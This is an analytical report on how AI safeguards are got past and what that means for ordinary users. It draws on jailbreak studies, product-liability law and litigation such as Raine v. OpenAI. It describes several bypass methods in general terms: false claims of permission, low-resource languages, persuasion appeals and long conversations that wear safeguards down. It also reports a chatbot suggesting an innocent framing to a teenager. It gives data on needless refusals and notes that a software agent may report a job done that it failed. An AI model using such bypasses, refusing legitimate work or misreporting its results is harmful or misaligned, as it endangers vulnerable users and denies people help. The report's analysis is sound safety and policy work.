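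The model leaves out several reasons to act sooner. A criminal may need money now or fear arrest. An attacker who can use a jailbreak without revealing it can profit today and still have it next year. The post also assumes that attackers plan strategically, which seems more plausible for a well-funded intelligence agency than for most of the people in the Talos logs. Its author acknowledges that the value of misuse could grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

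The absence of sophisticated jailbreaks from the logs in the Talos research is weak evidence that attackers have none. An attacker who can succeed with a simple lie has no reason to use anything better, so we would expect the same logs if attackers were saving their jailbreaks, though this doesn't establish that anyone is. According to the post, some skilled groups may not have started looking for jailbreaks because models are still too weak to be useful to them. If attackers are saving jailbreaks or have yet to look for them, safeguards could do worse against future attackers than their current record suggests.

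### What simple deception means for the dispute

The sceptics are right that many published jailbreaks are unlike most of the misuse investigators have found. A developer could spend months defending against strangely encoded prompts and still have a model that helps anyone who claims to own the target. This supports Evtimov's complaint about unrealistic attackers and is a good reason to move some research towards false claims of permission and tasks split across long sessions.

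The same evidence weakens the argument that misuse is rare because jailbreaking is hard. If a one-sentence lie often works, attackers don't need to be able to follow the research literature. Harm that looks like ordinary use may be especially easy. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested nine AI models that operate a phone on the user's behalf. Most rarely refused instructions to misuse the phone, and they succeeded more often at tasks that resemble normal phone use, such as online fraud. These were test tasks, not real crimes, but the results suggest that the weakness extends beyond hacking.

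Most of this evidence is about hacking, fraud and propaganda, where a harmful request can look almost identical to a legitimate one. A claim of permission is much less plausible from someone who wants help making a biological weapon. Davies's team found that one model's safeguards were much harder to get past on biological misuse than on other subjects, so a casual lie would probably have failed there. Research on more elaborate jailbreaks is most useful for subjects like this, where attackers are more likely to need them and a single success could do the most harm.

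## Where does ordinary use end and a jailbreak begin?

People can get past a model's safeguards without trying to. A chatbot may stop steering someone in distress towards help after months of conversation, or a user may ask a question in a language in which the model rarely refuses. These prompts can look much like an attacker's, so it is hard to sort failures into ordinary use and abuse. Courts have to sort them anyway, because companies accused of causing harm now argue that the user misused the product.

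### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

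Long conversations are riskier for two reasons. Small chances of failure add up over many replies, just as they do over many users, and the weakening that OpenAI describes would raise the chance of failure per reply as the conversation goes on. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk to the heaviest users, and single-message tests measure neither effect.

A person who accidentally wears down a safeguard may leave a record much like that of an attacker who spreads requests over a long conversation.

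OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people have conversations in which such a failure could be dangerous:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

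OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would show them, even though OpenAI calls the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". The estimates are rough because searches for something this rare produce many false positives, and some users appear in more than one row.

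OpenAI tested its models on these conversations by selecting cases that were especially likely to produce a bad answer. This is close to worst-case evaluation, although the users it is meant to protect are not attackers. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated an October 2025 update of GPT-5 as 91% compliant with the company's intended behaviour, compared with 77% for the August version. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, the remaining 9% does not measure how often the model fails real users. For real traffic, the company estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself, so many bad replies could remain.

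Even experts disagreed about what counted as a bad reply. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. In February 2026 it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI has since given models short summaries of safety-relevant context to help them notice risks that become clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

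These results suggest that developers can reduce this weakness considerably once they test for it. But OpenAI chose the cases, defined the intended behaviour and reported the results while facing lawsuits on the same subject. Independent tests on long conversations would be much better evidence.

### A mother tongue can be an unusual input

A question in Telugu is ordinary for the more than 80 million people who speak it natively, but unusual for a team that trains and tests its safeguards mostly in English. Attackers have used translation as a jailbreak for that reason.

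In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues distinguished people who get past the safeguards unintentionally, by writing in their own language, from attackers who pick a language and combine it with malicious instructions. They found that in the unintentional case, harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the same difference has since appeared in newer ones.

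Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, gave six models 200 plainly harmful requests in each of ten languages. A language model judged the answers. For four of the languages, the share of unsafe answers was:

| Model | English | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
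| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% |

The language made little difference to the two closed models. Across the four open models, the average rate without any jailbreak was about 8% in English and 46% in Telugu. An evaluator who tested Llama 3.1 8B only in English would not have known that it answered about half of the same requests in Bengali or Telugu.

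Meta lists eight supported languages for its Llama 3.1 models, and Turkish, Bengali and Telugu are not among them. The company could therefore say that writing to the model in Telugu is not an intended use. But it is easy to predict that people will write to a widely available model in the languages they speak, and in law, what a maker could predict often matters more than what it intended.

Atil and colleagues also tried two jailbreaks. One raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were unsafe from 6% to 74% in English but lowered it from 50% to 40% in Telugu. Under the other, Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but it answered 44% of requests unsafely in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. A model that handles ordinary Swahili requests well and resists an attack in English may therefore fail when someone uses that attack in Swahili.

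The unsafe rates leave out answers the judge labelled invalid, and the researchers had no Swahili speaker to check its labels. The figures are baseline rates, not failure rates for typical Telugu speakers. They matter most for people who might send a harmful request without hostile intent, such as a teenager asking about self-harm.

### Persuading a model without meaning to attack it

Most people have some practice at persuasion and may use it on a chatbot without thinking of it as a way around a safeguard. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research on this by Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton business school, with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, known for his work on how people influence each other. The published study tested models from three leading companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

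An earlier version, from July 2025, describes the experiment. The researchers made two requests that GPT-4o mini was supposed to refuse, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a regulated drug. They tested seven familiar principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority, scarcity and reciprocity. For each principle and each request, they ran 1,000 conversations with a persuasive appeal and 1,000 with a similar message that lacked it, for a total of 28,000. The model complied in 72.0% of the conversations with an appeal and 33.3% of those without one.

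The doubled compliance rate does not mean that harm doubled. Half of the requests asked for a mild insult, which is harmless to a user who wants one, and the model already complied with a third of the control requests. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, and a pilot test on the full GPT-4o found a much weaker effect. The study is good evidence that everyday social pressure can change a model's behavior, but the size of the effect could be very different in a current flagship product.

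The result still makes it harder to define a jailbreak by its wording. Someone who mentions that a professor recommended asking is appealing to authority, whether or not the professor exists. The model usually can't check such a claim, as with the claims of permission in the Talos logs.

Behaviour over time offers better clues to intent. A person who rewords a refused request twenty times is more likely to be trying to defeat a safeguard than someone who makes one persuasive request. But a frustrated nurse with a legitimate question might also try twenty times, and someone in a crisis may keep returning to the same subject because of the crisis. So intent is a poor basis for deciding which failures a developer should try to prevent, though it may matter a great deal in assigning blame.

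### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the product was defectively designed and had inadequate warnings. It makes both claims under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and under negligence, which does.

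According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents say their son Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to treat it as a confidant. They argue that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations but never did. In their complaint, quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025), they say the death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case".

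OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that the chatbot caused the death (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*). The company argued that if the death had any legal cause, it was at least partly Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism from the filing. Defendants usually list every available defence at this stage because they may lose any they omit, so the list doesn't show which argument OpenAI would rely on at a trial.

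OpenAI argues more specifically that Adam got around its protections. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. OpenAI also said that he broke its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safeguards, and that it warns users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the court needed to see more of them along with facts about his mental health and circumstances.

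The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, who had used ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work. Adam's parents accept that he got past some refusals. They say he did this by giving an innocent purpose for his questions, an idea the chatbot itself had suggested. If that is right, he did use a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it took no skill and ChatGPT helped him find it.

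The 100 referrals can support either side. They may show that the safeguards worked many times and Adam ignored or avoided them, or that the system repeatedly detected a child in danger and carried on with the conversation. The fairer reading depends on what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, so a jury, if there is one, will have to look at the full record.

No court had settled the question by December 2026. In February, a judge joined *Raine* with other suits in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a coordinated proceeding that began with twelve cases, according to the National Law Review. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

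The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias was 15. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that conversations about ancient philosophy had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, so his case also began with ordinary use.

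A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families would still have their negligence claims, and foreseeability matters for those too.

### The New York Times and abnormal prompting

OpenAI made a similar argument in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles, and its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from those articles almost word for word.

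In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that The Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It argued that The Times had made tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, had broken the terms of use, and had given the model parts of the articles it wanted the model to reproduce. It added that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way. The Times replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence that they copied its work.

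How much the prompting matters depends on what the examples are supposed to prove. One strange prompt that produces an article is strong evidence that the model has stored a copy, even though ordinary readers would never write that prompt. Similarly, one confirmed jailbreak is enough to show that a weakness exists. But the Times also claims that ChatGPT competes with its journalism, and OpenAI's defence is that training on the articles was fair use, which depends partly on the effect on the market. How often real users get copied text matters a great deal in judging that effect.

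The court has not treated abnormal prompting as a reason to end the case. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some claims but let the main copyright claims go ahead, including a claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. In January 2026, he upheld an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that might.

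Those conversations could provide evidence about typical use, which the newspaper's own examples can't. If a random sample of 20 million contained no copied articles, the rule of three would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million conversations, at least for the period they cover. That would help OpenAI on the question of market harm, but it wouldn't show that the model had not stored the articles.

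### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

European law does not draw a strict line between proper use and abuse. The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to assess the risks of both intended use and this kind of misuse, though this requirement does not apply yet.

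Suppose a company sells an assistant that scores job applications, and the instructions tell recruiters to read every application themselves. A busy recruiter who accepts the scores without reading the applications is misusing the product, but the company should expect it. The company should also expect some applicants to hide instructions in their CVs, since security agencies have warned about this for years. But it might reasonably fail to foresee an attack that took a specialist team weeks to discover.

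The Act does not require a provider to prevent every foreseeable misuse. According to its introductory text, providers need not give a high-risk system additional training specifically to address such misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. They can respond in other ways, such as redesigning the surrounding product or writing clearer instructions.

The AI Act mostly sets duties for companies, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out when an injured person can claim compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the victim of a chatbot-assisted scam usually couldn't use it to recover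 stolen money.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the introductory text, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Courts must also consider the specific needs of the people for whom the product is intended. A company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers would therefore have trouble arguing that the chatbot only had to be safe for careful adults.

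Three further rules limit what a company can gain by blaming the user:

- Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.
- A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so terms of service that forbid jailbreaks would not by themselves defeat a claim.
- If a defect and someone else's action together cause an injury, the company remains fully liable to the injured person. The introductory text gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness.

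The last rule could matter when a jailbreak hurts a bystander. If an attacker jailbreaks a model and uses its answers to injure someone, the victim could argue that weak safeguards made the model defective and that the attacker's guilt is no defense. The victim would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, though courts can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A successful jailbreak would not be enough to prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect software. The outcome would probably depend on how hard the jailbreak was and whether comparable products resisted it.

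But if the injured person is the one who misused the product, a court may reduce or refuse compensation according to that person's share of the fault.

### Foreseeable misuse in US law

Product liability in the United States comes mainly from state law, which varies, and California's rules are the most relevant to Raine. A plaintiff there can prove a design defect in either of two ways. One is to show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, describes the Raine family as making this argument. The other is to show that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost.

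Misuse is a complete defence in California only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable but the injured person was partly at fault, a jury can divide the responsibility and reduce the damages.

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to make cars safer in a crash, because crashes are a foreseeable part of driving even though nobody buys a car to crash it. The court rejected manufacturers' long-standing argument that they had no duty to design for collisions, but said they did not have to build a crash-proof vehicle. By the same reasoning, chatbot developers would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable jailbreaks but would not have to stop all of them.

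Such reasoning applies most directly to chatbots if courts treat them as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The design features at issue included a lack of safeguards. The ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge in the Raine case, and lawyers told the Daily Journal that the case could also depend on whether the constitutional right to free speech protects ChatGPT's answers.

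In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits in detail. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They cite how easily users can get round some of the protections as evidence that the safety claims were misleading. A company that advertises its safeguards to parents is in a poor position to blame a teenager who got past them.

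### When blaming the user works

The defence that a user did not use a product responsibly is weakest when a reasonable maker would have expected what the user did. A reasonable maker would clearly expect people to write in their own language and to talk to a chatbot for a long time. OpenAI has said publicly that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it would now struggle to call that failure unforeseeable. However, it said this four months after Adam Raine's death, and the statement does not show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

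A simple false excuse is a harder case. The user was dishonest, but developers have known since 2022 that such excuses can work, and OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing safeguards, which shows that it expected some people to try. Here the defence seems more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim. A court might also expect less self-control from a child in crisis than from an adult who lied to get help with a crime.

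The case for blaming the user is probably strongest when an adult knowingly used a difficult, previously unknown jailbreak and was the only person hurt. If the developer had seriously tested its safeguards and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, it is hard to see what more the user could reasonably have expected.

A developer is not always at fault for misuse it could foresee. A knife manufacturer can foresee stabbings, but courts do not call every knife defective, because no practical design cuts only food. A developer can make the same argument about a model that writes phishing emails, though it is less convincing for one that gives detailed weapon instructions.

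Companies may also argue that they could foresee misuse in general but not what a particular person would do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument is stronger if his conversations looked harmless than if they contained clear threats that a monitoring system could have caught.

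The victims of a gunman who used ChatGPT never agreed to its terms and had no say in how he used it, so nobody can accuse them of using it irresponsibly. His guilt may still relieve the company of liability in an American court if the judge decides that his crime was too remote from anything the company did.

Jailbreak research may gradually narrow the defence, because a weakness is easier to foresee once it has been published. Ignorance offers a developer limited protection, since courts can consider what a reasonable developer would have discovered as well as what this one knew. Thorough tests do create a record of failures that a plaintiff could later use, and a cautious lawyer might be tempted to advise fewer of them. But a developer that found a weakness, assessed its severity and took sensible steps to reduce it would usually have a stronger case in court than one that didn't test.

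## What do safeguards against rare attacks cost ordinary users?

Safeguards against jailbreaks also burden people who never attempt one. A disguised attack may look the same to a safeguard as an ordinary question, so developers usually have to block more ordinary questions to stop more attacks.

### The safety margin

In effect, a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. If everyone asked plainly, most weapons requests would score high and most homework questions low, so a cutoff in between would cause few mistakes. But attackers reword their requests to lower the score, and to catch them the developer has to lower the cutoff into a range where most requests are harmless. The publisher of the reading assistant could defeat the role-play trick by blocking every question about plots, but that would also turn away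 the parent who wants a short description of a book.

Anthropic calls this range of blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through when a margin is in place. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which also makes a successful jailbreak more likely to be minor.

When harmful requests are rare, it is easy to underestimate how many harmless conversations a safeguard will flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 80 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer made the classifier strict enough to catch 90%, the share of harmless conversations flagged might rise to 3%. The classifier would then catch 10 more harmful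 conversations and flag about 20,000 more harmless ones.

| | Original cutoff | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Even with the original cutoff, fewer than 1% of flagged conversations are harmful. The classifier still has some use, because a flagged conversation is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. But for half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless conversations. The wider margin catches ten more harmful conversations but blocks 19,998 more harmless ones, or about 2,000 for each additional harmful conversation caught.

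### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a small group. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be under 5%. Biology users were in roughly that position. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

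*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from around the launch, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology, a subject much closer to dangerous material. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but a classifier that blocked all 15 biology questions was clearly not picking out dangerous ones.

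Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a student who got the fallback would have lost little. But the fallback didn't always work smoothly. In the tool used for this test, a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and says the over-blocking had become a running joke.

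The safeguards also made it harder to evaluate the model in typical use. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A score from such a test combines the performance of two models. It may reflect what a customer gets, but only if the customer's work triggers the safeguards about as often as the test does.

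Anthropic said it accepted these false positives for two reasons. It wanted to protect against catastrophe, since its assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It also wanted to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months while it made the classifiers more precise. People asking about biology therefore bore much of the burden of an early release that mainly benefited everyone else, including Anthropic, which could start charging for the model sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

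The company has since loosened them in three steps, apart from a classifier it added after the model's suspension in June, which flagged more harmless coding work:

| Date | What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| September 2026 (Fable 5.1) | More precise cybersecurity safeguards, and permission to look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
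| November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | A new version of the model and its safeguards | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic asked experts for feedback on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. It also checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now get through far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5. In August the company said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

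Blocks can fall because a company changes its policy as well as because its classifier becomes more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September improvement to the company's decision to let the public model search for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. The November figures are for a model whose safeguards Anthropic says are as robust as before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, its better classifier made many of the earlier blocks unnecessary. Outside tests of the old and new safeguards against the same attacks would be stronger evidence than the company's own account.

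### Needless refusals in other models

Researchers have measured needless refusals for years, though less often than jailbreaks. XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to the problem, used 250 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and found that, among 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six newer models prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic tests of needless refusal were close to saturated, leaving little room to tell models apart.

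Refusal rates still differ widely between models on more specialized tests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one involving a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous germ, and one a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

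A model's refusal rate turned out to be a poor guide to its judgement. The researchers also calculated a score known as Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores zero on *J* if it refuses everything or nothing, and one if it refuses every high-risk prompt and no harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors' because it refused more harmless prompts without getting better at catching high-risk ones. But *J* counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct, even though these prompts were framed as legitimate research. A scientist working on an antidote to a toxin might reasonably call some of those refusals false positives too.

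*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a cybersecurity competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three AI models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to harden systems (close off weaknesses before an attacker can use them). The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so current rates could be quite different.

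The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Riskier requests don't fully explain the difference. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the statement, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. Attackers in the Talos logs often got help by making the same claim to newer models. An unverified claim is a poor signal, since trusting it helps liars and distrusting it penalizes honest people for explaining themselves.

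### Ways to reduce the cost

Fallback answers make each false positive less disruptive for the user. They work well when a weaker model can answer the harmless question but can't give an attacker much help, as with the giraffe question. They do much less for a drug researcher who needs the stronger model's abilities, because the safeguard withholds those abilities.

Vetted access is meant for people like that researcher. Anthropic offers Mythos, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded both programs and that organizations doing beneficial work can apply. OpenAI similarly offers a less restricted service to select institutions, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard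 safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers.

With this approach, the developer checks the person or institution making a request instead of guessing from a single request, which provides the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said models lack. But it favours people with an institution behind them. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organizations, and a student, a patient or a small clinic may never qualify for such a program. Vetting also can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

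Monitoring after the fact lets a developer block fewer requests up front and look for patterns later. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. With this approach, fewer users are blocked, but everyone gives up some privacy. After feedback from business customers, Anthropic let eligible ones return to zero retention while it prepared the customer-side monitoring described earlier. Monitoring also comes too late if one answer can do serious damage.

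A developer could also hide a safeguard from users. Anthropic did this with one set of Fable 5's safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and made the safeguards visible. Users who don't know that a safeguard has changed an answer can't correct for it or look elsewhere.

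### When a refusal is itself a danger

False positives can cause harm as well as annoyance. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use a model without safeguards while defenders often have to use the ones their organizations approve. The problem may be worse when the defence is automated, because a person can reword a refused request, but a software agent might fail to secure a system and still report that the job is done. In medicine, someone who can't get help understanding a symptom may wait too long to see a doctor, or ask a less reliable model.

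On this view, refusals can reduce safety as well as convenience. A refusal that leaves a hospital's network open to attack should be counted as a safety failure, along with a jailbreak that helps someone break in. But refusal rates alone can't show how much harm results, since many people who are refused will find the answer another way.

The counterargument is that the worst misuse would do more harm than a very large number of refusals. Anthropic makes this argument about biology, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. In September 2026, the company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording does not establish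 what the scientists intended, but the case makes the concern harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

The earlier illustration roughly shows when this reply succeeds. With the original cutoff, the classifier blocks about 125 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so it is worth using if stopping a harmful conversation prevents at least 125 times as much harm as a needless block causes. For the extra blocks from the wider margin to be worthwhile, it would have to prevent about 2,000 times as much. A real chance of preventing a pandemic would easily justify either, but preventing one more phishing email probably wouldn't justify the wider margin, especially if the attacker could get the same email from another model.

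This is a strong argument for blocking advanced virology, where the uplift could be large and professionals can apply for access, but a much weaker one for blocking school biology. The August update suggests that Anthropic could let most elementary questions through while still catching dangerous ones, so the main benefit of those blocks was an earlier release. The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, where serious harm is possible but defenders need many of the same abilities every day.

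## What happened when the US government acted on one narrow jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. Officials had to decide how much one reported technique should count against a product with hundreds of millions of users, without an agreed standard for judging how serious it was. The shutdown prompted Anthropic and several other companies to start drafting such a standard.

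### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In April it had given an earlier model, Mythos, to a small group of companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and had said that Mythos's hacking skills were too dangerous for public release. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the newer Mythos 5, so only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous.

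Testers had already spent a lot of time attacking those safeguards. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, drew about 100,000 attempts. They produced two jailbreaks that worked only on specific, simpler tasks, and no universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreak of the finished product on complex, realistic tasks.

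Public claims of jailbreaks followed soon after the launch. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got answers on sensitive topics in hacking and chemistry, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic's safety margin makes such examples hard to judge from outside. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks when the government acted on one. It has a commercial reason to advertise that number, which means little unless we know what each jailbreak unlocks.

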